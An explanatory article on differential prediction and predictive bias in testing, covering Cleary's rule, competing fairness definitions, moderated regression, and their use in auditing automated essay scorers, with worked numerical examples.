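# Differential prediction and predictive bias in educational testing, and their use in audits of automated essay scoring

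## Background: tests, criteria, regression lines and machine-scored essays

Differential prediction occurs when the same test score predicts different outcomes for different groups. For example, applicants from one group who score 500 on a college admissions test might go on to earn higher grades than applicants from another group with the same score. Testing specialists also call this predictive bias, although they dispute whether it shows a fault in the test. They developed the idea for admissions tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and auditors now apply versions of it to computer programs that score student essays.

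The *predictor* is the score whose fairness is in question. The *criterion* is the result that researchers check it against, usually first-year college grades for an admissions test. The *focal group* is the group whose treatment they want to check, and the *reference group* is the one they compare it with.

### Forecasting grades from test scores

The table below lists eight invented students. The last column gives the grades they would earn at a second college, where each focal student's grade is 0.3 points higher.

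| Student | Group | Test score | Grade at College A | Forecast for College A | Prediction error | Grade at College B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference | 500 | 2.7 | 2.6 | +0.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Reference | 600 | 3.1 | 3.0 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | Reference | 600 | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | Reference | 700 | 3.5 | 3.4 | +0.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Focal | 400 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | Focal | 500 | 2.9 | 2.6 | +0.3 | 3.2 |
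| 7 | Focal | 500 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | Focal | 600 | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 3.2 |

The forecasts come from a *regression line*, the straight line through the data that makes the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. A *prediction error* is the actual grade minus the forecast. For College A the line is

forecast grade = 0.6 + 0.004 × test score.

The 0.6 is the intercept, the value the line would have at a score of zero. The 0.004 is the slope, so 100 more points on the test raise the forecast by 0.4.

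No test predicts grades exactly, and one student's error is almost no evidence about bias. Student 6's grade was 0.3 above the forecast, and student 3's was 0.3 below it. Bias depends on whether the errors within a group tend to go in one direction. At College A the errors add up to zero in both the reference group and the focal group, and fitting a line to either group alone would give the same line. The test is therefore unbiased there by the definition that T. Anne Cleary proposed in 1968, the best known of several competing definitions.

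At College B, by contrast, a line fitted to the reference students predicts an average grade of 2.6 for the focal students, who actually average 2.9. This is *underprediction*: the group does better on the criterion than its scores predict. *Overprediction* is the reverse. A college that fitted a single line to all eight students would get 1.3 + 0.003 × score, which is 0.1 too low on average for the focal group and 0.1 too high for the reference group. Applicants can lose places because of such errors. At College B, the two focal students who scored 500 average 3.0 and the two reference students who scored 600 average 2.9, but anyone ranking applicants by test score would take the reference students first.

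### What a gap in average scores can show

The reference students average 600 on the test and the focal students 500. Researchers usually express such a gap in standard deviation units to compare it across tests with different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average (it is the square root of the average squared distance from it). For these eight scores, the standard deviation is about 87 points, so the gap is about 1.15 standard deviations.

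This large gap is the same at both colleges, but the test's predictions are unbiased at only one of them, so the gap alone cannot show whether the test is biased. Equal averages would not show that the test is unbiased either. If the testing agency added 100 points to every focal student's score, the two groups' averages would match, but the reference group's line at College A would then overpredict the focal students' grades by 0.4.

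A letter to the Regents of the University of California treated racial and income gaps in admissions scores as proof of bias. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for testing specialists, replied in *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019). It cited a passage from the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's rulebook, which holds that such gaps do not in themselves show bias but should bring "heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias". NCME also attributed the gaps to disparities in educational opportunity. The passage does not establish that causal claim, because it leaves the cause of the gaps open to investigation.

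Whether a difference in scores is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure, which specialists call the construct. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) count a test as fair when differences in scores come only from differences in the skills in the construct. For example, people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage on an English test. They consider this advantage allowable because knowing the alphabet is part of knowing English.

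Test developers also check single questions for differential item functioning. They match people from two groups on ability, usually by total test score, and test whether one group is still more likely to get a question right. This can identify a badly written question, but it involves no criterion, so it cannot show whether the whole score predicts grades equally well for both groups.

### True scores and reliability

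Test scores also contain luck. A student who took a second version of the same test next week would probably get a somewhat different score. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of this, splits the observed score *X* into two parts:

*X* = *T* + *E*,

where *T* is the *true score* and *E* the measurement error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average of the observed scores over many repetitions of the measurement. The investigator has to decide what counts as a repetition (new questions, another day, a different rater), so one person can have several true scores, depending on the question asked.

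*Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, variance being the square of the standard deviation:

reliability = variance of *T* / variance of *X*.

On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points and a reliability of 0.90, the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 100 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 32 points. Two students whose scores differ by 20 points may well have the same true score.

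A student's "true score" includes any error that recurs every time they take the test, so despite its name it can differ from their real ability. For example, if wordy questions on a mathematics test lower the scores of students who read English poorly by 30 points every time, that penalty is part of their true score. Lee and Harris treat such effects, and consistent rater bias, as threats to validity (whether the score measures what it should), and note that they rarely play any role in estimates of reliability. A highly reliable test can therefore be consistently unfair to some students.

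### How a machine scores an essay

*Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020) defines automated scoring as the use of computer algorithms to score open-ended answers by mimicking human scoring. Testing programs adopt it because it returns scores faster and at lower cost.

Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari, in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), describe the usual way to build an automated essay scoring model. A testing program collects essays from students like those it will later test. At least two trained raters independently score each essay against a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. Developers then divide the essays into a training set and a held-out set. They fit competing models to the training essays, pick the best, and test it on the held-out essays, because a model with many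 adjustable numbers can fit the quirks of its training essays and then do worse on new ones. This test does not protect against biased raters, though, since the held-out scores come from the same scoring process.

The earliest essay-scoring models used word frequencies and hand-crafted features, according to *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025). A feature is a number computed from the text, such as a count of grammatical errors, and a regression combines the features to predict the human score. A feature can predict that score well without measuring the quality of the writing. Better writers tend to write longer essays, so length correlates with high human scores, but Madnani and colleagues warn that a model that relies mainly on length will not give fair scores.

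Around 2016, researchers began to score essays with neural networks, which do not use hand-crafted features. Software splits the essay into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers. The network's layers combine these into one list for the whole essay, and a final layer turns that list into a score. Early networks agreed with human raters more closely than feature-based models did, especially on longer and more complex essays, according to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026).

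The next step was BERT, a 2018 language model that had already learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words in a huge body of text. To adapt it for scoring, developers replace the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score, then train the model further on scored essays, which is called fine-tuning. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari report a comparison on two writing tasks in which BERT roughly matched a feature-based model with 1,500 training essays and outperformed it with more. A network without BERT's earlier language training still performed worse than BERT with 15,000 essays. Developers can usually interpret the few weights of a feature-based model but not the millions of parameters in a network, so the source of a difference between groups is harder to trace in a network.

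The newest method is to prompt a large language model. A developer writes a prompt with the rubric, the essay and perhaps a few scored examples, and takes the score from the model's reply. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) says the method is appealing because it reduces the work of handcrafting features.

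For an audit, the important difference lies in the scorer's tie to the human raters. Training pulls a scorer toward the scores that a particular set of raters gave. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, points out that a model trained to minimize squared error is in effect estimating the average human score for essays like the one in front of it. If the raters were harsh on some group's writing, and the text carries signs of the group, the model will tend to learn the harshness. Nothing comparable ties a prompted model to the testing program's own raters, apart from the rubric and any examples in the prompt. It may be stricter than they are across the board, or bunch its scores in the middle of the scale, and any lean for or against a group may come from its earlier training. (A large language model that developers fine-tune on human scores belongs with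 the trained scorers.)

Uto finds that prompted models are promising when few scored essays are available, but fine-tuned BERT-style models still tend to be more accurate when many are available. This finding rests on studies from 2023 to 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Measuring agreement with human raters

Developers usually report how well a machine matches human raters as *quadratic weighted kappa*, or QWK. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, an evaluation of the machine scoring of state tests that became a matter of dispute in Texas, includes it among its metrics. The starting point is Cohen's kappa,

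κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the share of essays on which two scorers agree and *P*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. The quadratic version gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale with *n* categories, a pair of scores *i* and *j* earns a credit of 1 − ((*i* − *j*)/(*n* − 1))². With a little algebra the whole thing reduces to

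QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired scores) / (average squared difference if the pairing were random).

A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give an example in which one rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 1 and 3. The average squared difference is 2/3 and random pairing would give 4/3, so QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, they still disagree by the same amount, but QWK rises to nearly 0.79 because the scores are more spread out.

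A common rule accepts a scorer only if its QWK with human scores is at least 0.70. Doewes and colleagues trained one kind of model on the same essays with two different targets. The model reached 0.662 and failed when the target was the mean of two raters' scores, but reached 0.740 and passed when the target was their sum.

Rater error also limits QWK. Uto shows that a machine that gave every essay its true score would reach a QWK of about the square root of the human scores' reliability. For the ASAP essays, a standard public collection on eight topics, that ceiling averages 0.926, while the QWK between two human raters is 0.754. On the same collection, Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari list an average of 0.699 for a feature-based model and 0.801 for a BERT model with added features. A machine can thus agree with human scores better than one rater agrees with another, but the comparison favors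 the machine because its target often combines two raters' scores and so contains less error than either score alone. The ceiling also assumes that raters err independently, and averaging their scores does not remove errors they share.

QWK is poor at detecting unfairness to a small group. For example, a machine's scores and a rater's might have the same average and spread, with a QWK of 0.75. If the machine's score were then lowered by 0.3 standard deviations for every essay from a group that had average scores before the change and makes up a tenth of the writers, QWK would fall to about 0.747, a drop that a developer monitoring it would not notice.

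### From admissions tests to essay scorers

Auditors therefore look at the errors group by group, as researchers do with admissions tests. In an admissions study, the test score is the predictor and college grades are the criterion. A scoring audit uses the machine score as the predictor and a human score as the criterion. The machine underpredicts a focal group if that group's essays earn higher human scores than other essays with the same machine score, and overpredicts it if they earn lower ones.

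The parallel is imperfect because grades come months after the test, from other people judging other work, whereas the human rater reads the same essay that the machine scored. If the machine learned from raters with the same habits, comparing its scores with the human rater's will not reveal an error that both make, such as marking down a dialect.

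## Choosing a definition of bias

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by American employers and by colleges that take federal money, and critics soon asked whether hiring and admissions tests broke the law. To answer them, testing specialists needed a definition of bias. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) lists more than a dozen that appeared between 1966 and 1976. Many of these definitions conflict, so a test can be unbiased by one and heavily biased by another.

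### Cleary's rule

T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the SAT, studied how well the test predicted grades at three integrated colleges. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for members of a group if, in predicting the intended criterion, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". Her better-known 1968 article adds that the errors are distances from the common regression line, the single line used for everyone.

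If *X* is the test score, *Y* the criterion and *G* the group, the rule is

E(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = E(*Y* | *X* = *x*) for every score *x* and every group *g*.

The left side is the average criterion score of people in group *g* who score *x* on the test. The right side is the average for everyone who scores *x*. When the relationship is a straight line, the groups must share an intercept and a slope. Researchers check this by adding a group term to the regression equation.

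A test is biased if it predicts a group's grades too low or too high, even though members of the group gain places when the prediction is too high. Cleary thought the term "bias" might connote "unfair," particularly when the prediction is too low.

The rule does not require equal average scores or equal admission rates. It also allows predictions to be less precise for one group, as long as the errors average out to zero within each group. It takes the criterion as given. If professors mark one group down unfairly and that group's test scores are correspondingly lower, the predictions will be accurate and the test will pass. The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that discussions of fairness had assumed that "the available criterion score is a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure".

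### An example that meets the rule

Suppose that test scores and grades both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The reference group averages 0 on both. The focal group averages −1 on the test and −0.5 on the criterion. In both groups

*Y* = 0.5*X* + error,

and the scores and errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. One line fits both groups, so the test meets Cleary's rule exactly.

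The college admits everyone who scores above 0 on the test, and a student succeeds by scoring above 0 on the criterion. The table shows what happens to each group, in percent. (The focal column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Outcome | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, would succeed | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| Admitted, would fail | 16.7 | 6.1 |
| Rejected, would succeed | 16.7 | 21.1 |
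| Rejected, would fail | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All admitted | 50.0 | 15.9 |
| All who would succeed | 50.0 | 30.9 |

The college rejects a third of the reference students who would have succeeded and about two thirds of the focal students who would have succeeded, even though no applicant's predicted grade is too low because of their group.

Both statements hold because the test predicts imperfectly. Among students with the same test score, the two groups earn the same grades on average, but among students who would earn the same grade, the focal students have lower test scores on average. A focal student with a criterion score of 0 is 0.5 above the group's average. Within each group, the line that predicts test scores from grades also has a slope of 0.5, so this student's expected test score is −1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.75. A reference student with the same criterion score has an expected test score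 of 0. Most of the dispute over definitions is about which of these comparisons matters more.

### Rules about who gets in

Thorndike's alternative compares the share of a group that the college admits with the share that would succeed. If *c* is the test cutoff and *s* is the criterion score that counts as success, his rule requires

P(*X* > *c* | *G*) / P(*Y* > *s* | *G*)

to be the same in every group. In the example the ratio is 0.50/0.50 = 1.0 for the reference group and 0.159/0.309 = 0.51 for the focal group. To equalize the ratios, the college could lower the focal cutoff to −0.5, which would admit 30.9% of the focal group. Thorndike advocated this rule. He accepted that colleges might need different cutoffs for different groups, and he located fairness in the use of the scores and not in the test.

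His ratio does not depend on whether the college admits the right people. A lottery that admitted 50% of the reference group and 30.9% of the focal group would satisfy it.

Nancy Cole's rule avoids that weakness by looking only at the students who would succeed. In *Bias in Selection*, a research report by Cole for the American College Testing Program that preceded her 1973 article of the same name, she proposed that these students should have the same chance of admission whatever their group:

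P(*X* > *c* | *Y* > *s*, *G*) is the same in every group.

The rate is 0.67 for the reference group and 0.32 for the focal group. Cole called this the equal opportunity model and recommended it for wide use in hiring and college admissions.

Robert Linn described the same calculation with the two conditions exchanged in 1973. His criterion is the share of admitted students who succeed,

P(*Y* > *s* | *X* > *c*, *G*),

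and it comes to 0.67 for the reference group and 0.61 for the focal group. The rates differ even though the groups share a regression line, because the admitted reference students have higher scores. They average 0.80 on the test, and the admitted focal students average 0.53. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Linn introduced this criterion without advocating it.

Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass avoided the problem of unequal averages in 1971 by looking only at applicants exactly at the cutoff. They required

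P(*Y* > *s* | *X* = *c*, *G*)

to be the same in every group, with a separate cutoff for each group if necessary. This put into practice a principle that Robert Guion had stated in 1966 for hiring: people with the same chance of succeeding at a job should have the same chance of getting it. In the example, the chance of success at the cutoff is 0.50 in both groups, so the college meets this rule as well as Cleary's.

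The two rules give different results when the test predicts less precisely for one group. An employer who wants at least a 70% chance of success has to set the cutoff at a predicted performance about half a standard error (the typical size of a prediction error) above the pass mark. Applicants from a group with larger errors therefore need a higher predicted performance to be selected. Cole considered this backwards because it penalizes applicants for the test's imprecision.

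Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined stricter combinations of conditions in 1976. One requires groups to have equal values of Cole's rate and equal rejection rates among applicants who would fail. In the example, those rejection rates are 0.67 and 0.91. Another requires equal success rates among the admitted, as in Linn's criterion, and equal failure rates among the rejected. Those failure rates are 0.67 and 0.75 in the example. Petersen and Novick did not advocate either combination.

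Cole also applied several of these rules to a hypothetical college with 100 places, 400 reference applicants and 100 focal applicants, using the same two distributions. Under Cleary's rule or Einhorn and Bass's, the cutoff is 0.71 for everyone, and the college admits 4 or 5 focal students. Thorndike's rule requires cutoffs of 0.11 for the focal group and 0.78 for the reference group, and the college admits about 13 focal students. Cole's rule lowers the focal cutoff to −0.02 and raises the reference cutoff to 0.81, and the college admits about 16 focal students.

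The choice of rule more than triples the number of focal students admitted but hardly affects the college's success rate. On these assumptions, about 76 of the 100 admitted students would succeed under the common cutoff and about 75 under Cole's rule.

### Darlington's proof that the rules conflict

Richard Darlington made the definitions easier to compare in 1971 by writing four of them as correlations. Let *r*(*GX*) be the correlation between group and test score, *r*(*GY*) the correlation between group and criterion, and *r*(*XY*) the correlation between test and criterion. His four criteria are

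1. *r*(*GX*) = *r*(*GY*) / *r*(*XY*)
2. *r*(*GX*) = *r*(*GY*)
3. *r*(*GX*) = *r*(*GY*) × *r*(*XY*)
4. *r*(*GX*) = 0

Criterion 1 corresponds to Cleary's rule. It holds when the partial correlation between group and criterion, controlling for test score, is zero. The numerator of that partial correlation is *r*(*GY*) − *r*(*GX*) × *r*(*XY*), and setting it to zero gives the formula. Criterion 3 reverses the roles of test and criterion: it requires group and test score to be uncorrelated among people with the same criterion score. Criterion 2 corresponds to Thorndike's rule, and criterion 4 allows no relationship between group and test score at all.

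The proof that they conflict is short. If a test meets criteria 1 and 2, then *r*(*GY*) / *r*(*XY*) = *r*(*GY*), which rearranges to

*r*(*GY*) × (1 − *r*(*XY*)) = 0.

Criteria 1 and 2 can both hold only if the groups do not differ on the criterion or the test predicts the criterion perfectly. The same is true of criteria 2 and 3, and of criteria 1 and 3 as long as the test correlates positively with the criterion. Criterion 4 is harder to reconcile with the others, because even a test that predicts perfectly violates it whenever the groups differ on the criterion.

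The criteria require very different gaps between the groups' average test scores. In the example, the focal group is 0.5 standard deviations behind on the criterion measure, and the test's correlation with that measure is 0.5 within each group. Criterion 1 therefore requires a test gap of 0.5/0.5 = 1.0 standard deviations, which is the gap in the example. Criterion 2 requires 0.5, criterion 3 requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and criterion 4 requires no gap.

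Criterion 1 therefore has the odd consequence that the worse a test predicts, the larger the gap has to be. If the test predicts poorly enough, criterion 1 cannot be met. For example, if group correlates 0.2 with the criterion variable and the test correlates only 0.1 with it, criterion 1 requires a correlation of 2 between group and test score, which is impossible. Under criterion 3, by contrast, a weaker test must have a smaller gap.

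Darlington defended criterion 3 with a causal argument. Ability affects how people do on a test, so once ability is held constant, group should make no further difference. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt replied in 1976 that researchers do not have ability to hold constant. They have a stand-in such as college grades, and grades earned years later cannot cause a score on an entrance exam. (Psychologists who do model ability itself call the corresponding property measurement invariance, and it too usually conflicts with Cleary's rule when groups differ in ability.)

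Criterion 2 is the geometric mean of criteria 1 and 3. Darlington called it a compromise that "may end up satisfying nobody", and he rejected all four of the criteria that carry his name.

Correlations capture only straight-line relationships, and Darlington's criteria sometimes match the other definitions only loosely. Cole wrote that her rule satisfies criterion 3, but in her own calculation the two groups' cutoffs are 0.83 apart, whereas criterion 3 would put them 0.75 apart. The gaps differ because successful reference students tend to succeed by a wider margin, so more of them also clear any given test cutoff.

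### The same definitions in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers began to define fairness for their models around 2011 and arrived at many of the same formulas as testing researchers. Hutchinson and Mitchell matched definitions from the two fields. The table lists their matches, with values from the example calculated using a cutoff of 0 for everyone.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Reference | Focal | Machine-learning name |
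|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Average criterion score at each test score | Same line | Same line | Sufficiency, closely related to calibration within groups |
| Einhorn and Bass | Chance of success at the cutoff | 0.50 | 0.50 | Sufficiency, at the cutoff only |
| Thorndike | Share admitted divided by share who would succeed | 1.00 | 0.51 | No common name |
| Cole | Share admitted among those who would succeed | 0.67 | 0.32 | Equal opportunity |
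| Linn | Share who succeed among the admitted | 0.67 | 0.61 | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, first pair | Cole's rate, and share rejected among those who would fail | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.32 and 0.91 | Equalized odds, or separation |
| Petersen and Novick, second pair | Linn's rate, and share who would fail among the rejected | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.61 and 0.75 | Sufficiency, for the decision |
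| Darlington's criterion 4 | Share admitted | 0.50 | 0.16 | Demographic parity |

Some of the matches hold only under certain conditions. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes in every group, whereas Cleary's rule requires only the same average outcome. The two coincide when test and criterion scores are jointly normal. Calibration also requires the score to equal the outcome it predicts, so among people to whom a model gives a 70% chance of success, 70% should succeed in each group. An SAT score of 600 becomes a forecast only when someone fits a regression line, so Cleary's rule requires only that the score forecast the same grade for everyone. Darlington's criterion 4 concerns the correlation between group membership and test score, and it becomes a rule about admission rates only when admission depends on a cutoff score.

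The conflict between definitions carried over to machine learning along with the formulas. In 2016 researchers disagreed about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and Hutchinson and Mitchell see that debate foreshadowed in the testing literature of 1976. Separation, sufficiency and demographic parity cannot hold at the same time except in special cases, and Darlington had found a similar conflict between definitions based on correlations.

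### Why mathematics cannot make the choice

Cole argued that Cleary's rule serves the college. A college that ranks applicants by predicted grades gets the students with the best prospects, but a student who could succeed has reason to care instead about their chance of getting in.

In one of Cole's invented cases, the test predicts poorly for the minority group and that group's regression line lies below the majority's. About 16% of the minority applicants could succeed, but a college that uses the correct line for each group, and so makes no consistent errors, admits none of them. Cole's rule would admit about 17% of the minority applicants and give potentially successful applicants in both groups the same chance of admission. The success rate of admitted students would fall from 81% to 75%. Cole thought that the institution should accept this drop, since it is the institution's job to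 find a better predictor.

The case against Cole's rule also concerns individual applicants. Under her cutoffs, the 100-place college admits a focal applicant who scores 0 and has a 50% chance of success, but rejects a reference applicant who scores 0.8 and has a 68% chance of success. Someone who believes that a college should judge each applicant on their own prospects will find this unfair. Thorndike conceded the point about his own rule, writing that fairness to individuals, based on predicted performance, and fairness based on the performance of groups "will always be in conflict".

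No one can tell from the data which of these complaints is worse. Hunter and Schmidt (1976) argued that each definition expresses an ethical position, and related the definitions to individualism and proportional representation. Linn (1976) wrote that "values are implicit in the models" and that people should deal with those values explicitly. In *A comparison of three models for determining test fairness*, a report for the US aviation authorities, Lewis (1978) concluded that the choice of model had to remain subjective, depending on the testing agency's goals and on further federal guidelines.

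Novick and Petersen wanted to drop the definitions altogether. They argued that the definitions obscured the real problem, which was "to find some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". In their approach, the college states how much it values each outcome and admits the applicants who raise the expected total value. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*, worked out the mathematics for a fixed number of places and for an unlimited number.

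For example, a college might count a success as +1, a failure as −1 and a rejection as 0. It should then admit anyone with a better than even chance of succeeding, which in the worked example means a score above 0 for either group. If it counts a focal student's success as +1.5 instead, it should admit focal applicants with a better than 40% chance. Their cutoff falls to −0.44, and the college admits about 29% of them instead of 15.9%.

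Darlington had made a similar proposal in 1971. A college would choose a number *k*, the difference in criterion scores it is willing to overlook to admit more of the focal group, and select on the adjusted prediction. With *k* = 0.5, Cole's 100-place college admits 20% of each group.

Unlike the other definitions, these methods require the college to state its values. They do not help it choose *k* or the value of a success. They are also awkward for a testing company, which would need every college's choices before it could report whether its test was fair.

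Still, the choice of definition does not depend only on values. Petersen and Novick found a logical fault in several definitions by restating each rule in terms of rejection and failure. Under Thorndike's rule, the 100-place college admits 13.3% of the focal group and 21.6% of the reference group, in each case 0.43 times the share of the group who would succeed. But it rejects 86.7% of the focal group and 78.4% of the reference group, which are 1.25 and 1.57 times the shares who would fail. By the restated rule, the same decisions are unfair to the reference group. It is hard to see what ethical view would make fairness depend on whether one counts acceptances or rejections.

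Cahan and Gamliel (2006), in *Definition and measurement of selection bias*, attribute this inconsistency to measuring bias as a ratio and use a difference instead. In the first example, subtracting the share who would succeed from the share admitted gives 0 for the reference group and −15 percentage points for the focal group. Subtracting the share who would fail from the share rejected gives 0 and +15, so both calculations show the same bias against the focal group.

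### Why the search stopped and Cleary's rule survived

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to fair selection. In the lead article, Petersen and Novick rejected both culture-fairness and group parity as "neither useful nor tenable". According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions seems to have halted immediately afterwards. That is slightly too strong, given the later papers by Lewis and by Cahan and Gamliel, but new definitions did become rarer.

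The specialists had proved that no one definition of bias could satisfy everyone, and they largely agreed that choosing among the definitions was not a technical question. Many turned to checking individual test questions for differential item functioning, which needs no outside criterion. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of the earlier work "ultimately disappointing" because it had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair.

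Cleary's rule is nevertheless the most widely used selection model, according to Jinghua Liu and Neil Dorans in a chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016). They give two reasons to favor it over Thorndike's and Cole's rules. First, it does not contradict itself when one counts failures instead of successes, since equal average grades at every score imply equal average shortfalls. Second, it is easy to calculate, whereas Thorndike's and Cole's rules depend on how many rejected applicants would have succeeded, which a college never observes.

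The second advantage is limited. A college has grades only for the students it admitted, so its regression lines may not describe the full pool of applicants. Linn's criterion needs no grades from rejected applicants either. In an audit of essay scoring, the advantage can disappear because human raters can score every essay in the sample.

Cleary's rule also suits a testing company. Linn's, Cole's and Thorndike's criteria all depend on where a college sets its cutoff, but the company can compare regression lines without knowing the cutoff. When the lines agree, a college can use the same regression equation for all applicants. Rules that require separate cutoffs later faced legal restrictions, at least in employment. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group, and Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights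 Act of 1991.

None of this shows that Cleary's definition of fairness is the right one. Her definition also had the advantage of being early. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) already called it the "traditional" model five years after her article, before Petersen and Novick had published their criticism of its rivals.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* adopted the idea under the name predictive bias. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) quotes the 2014 edition, which allows the term when groups differ "in the patterns of associations between test scores and other variables". The *Standards* mention that such differences can be found by comparing the slopes and intercepts of two groups or by measuring how far groups deviate from a common regression line. The Society for Industrial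 and Organizational Psychology states more directly in its 2018 principles for personnel selection that "slope and/or intercept differences between subgroups indicate predictive bias".

The 2014 *Standards* do not treat the absence of predictive bias as proof of fairness. They describe the central idea of fairness as removing "construct-irrelevant barriers to maximal performance for any examinee" (quoted in another chapter of Dorans and Cook). A mathematics test with wordy questions creates such a barrier for students who read English poorly, but it could still pass Cleary's rule if their college exams were equally wordy.

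## Running the regression test

To check a test against Cleary's rule, a researcher needs each student's test score, criterion score and group, and fits an equation that allows the two groups' regression lines to differ:

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃*XM*.

*X* is the test score and *Y* is the criterion. *M* is 1 for members of the focal group and 0 for members of the reference group, and *XM* is the product of *X* and *M*. Statisticians call the regression of *Y* on *X*, *M* and *XM* moderated regression because the group may moderate (change) the relationship between *X* and *Y*.

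For a reference student, *M* and *XM* are both zero, so the line is *b*₀ + *b*₁*X*. For a focal student, it is (*b*₀ + *b*₂) + (*b*₁ + *b*₃)*X*. The lines therefore differ by *b*₂ in intercept and *b*₃ in slope. If *b*₃ is zero and *b*₂ is negative, the focal line is lower at every score, so the reference line overpredicts the focal group's results.

### Fitting and comparing three models

Researchers usually fit the equation in stages:

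1. The common-line model has only the test score: *Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X*.
2. The parallel-lines model adds *b*₂*M*, so the intercepts can differ.
3. The separate-lines model also adds *b*₃*XM*, so the slopes can differ too.

Adding a term almost always raises *R*², the share of the variance in the criterion that the model explains, even if the term is useless. The researcher therefore tests whether *R*² rises by more than chance would produce. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) gives the usual order. The researcher first compares the separate-lines model with the common-line model to test whether the lines differ at all. The researcher then compares the separate-lines model with the parallel-lines model to test the slopes, and the parallel-lines model with the common-line model to test the intercepts. A researcher who has found a slope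 difference can skip the intercept test, because a slope difference already counts as bias under Cleary's definition.

Each comparison uses the statistic

*F* = [(*R*² of larger model − *R*² of smaller model) / *q*] / [(1 − *R*² of larger model) / (*n* − *p* − 1)],

where *q* is the number of added terms, *n* the number of students and *p* the number of terms in the larger model, not counting the intercept. A large *F* would be unlikely if the added terms made no difference in the population.

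Suppose a college measures test scores as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the reference group's average. The regression line for predicting first-year grades is 2.90 + 0.40*z* for the reference group and 2.71 + 0.40*z* for the focal group. The focal group makes up 10% of the students and has an average *z* of −0.8. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and grades scatter around each line with a standard deviation of 0.70.

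In this example, *b*₂ is −0.19 and *b*₃ is zero. The common-line model has an *R*² of 0.268, and both other models have 0.272. With 2,000 students, the *F* statistic for the difference in intercepts is about 12.5, far above the 3.85 needed for significance at the 5% level. *R*² rises by less than half a percentage point, even though the gap between the groups is 0.19 grade points at every score.

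Colleges often use several predictors. In *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (2016), Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce predict college grades from high school grades and three SAT section scores. Their parallel-lines model adds one group term to these four predictors, and their separate-lines model adds four products, each multiplying the group term by one predictor.

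### Choosing where zero is

The coefficient *b*₂ is the gap between the lines at *X* = 0. If the lines are parallel, the gap is the same at every score, so *b*₂ does not depend on where zero is placed on the score scale. Otherwise the gap at a score *x* is *b*₂ + *b*₃*x*, and moving the zero point changes *b*₂ and can reverse its sign.

For example, the focal line might be 2.71 + 0.30*z* instead. If the reference group averages 1,100 on the test with a standard deviation of 200, the focal group averages 940. The table shows the intercept difference for the same two lines with three choices of zero point.

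| Score treated as zero | Intercept difference, in grade points |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.36 |
| 940, the focal average | −0.11 |
| 1,100, the reference average | −0.19 |

The lines cross at 720, and the reference line overpredicts the grades of the focal-group members who score above that, about 86% of the group. The positive coefficient on the raw scale seems to show underprediction, but it measures the gap between the lines at a score of zero, and the SAT, which has a similar scale, does not give scores below 400.

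Researchers avoid this mistake by *centering* the scores, which means subtracting a chosen score from every student's score before fitting the model. Centering changes neither the predictions nor *b*₃. The focal group's average is a good choice for studying how the test works for a typical member of the group, and the college's cutoff is better for studying admission decisions.

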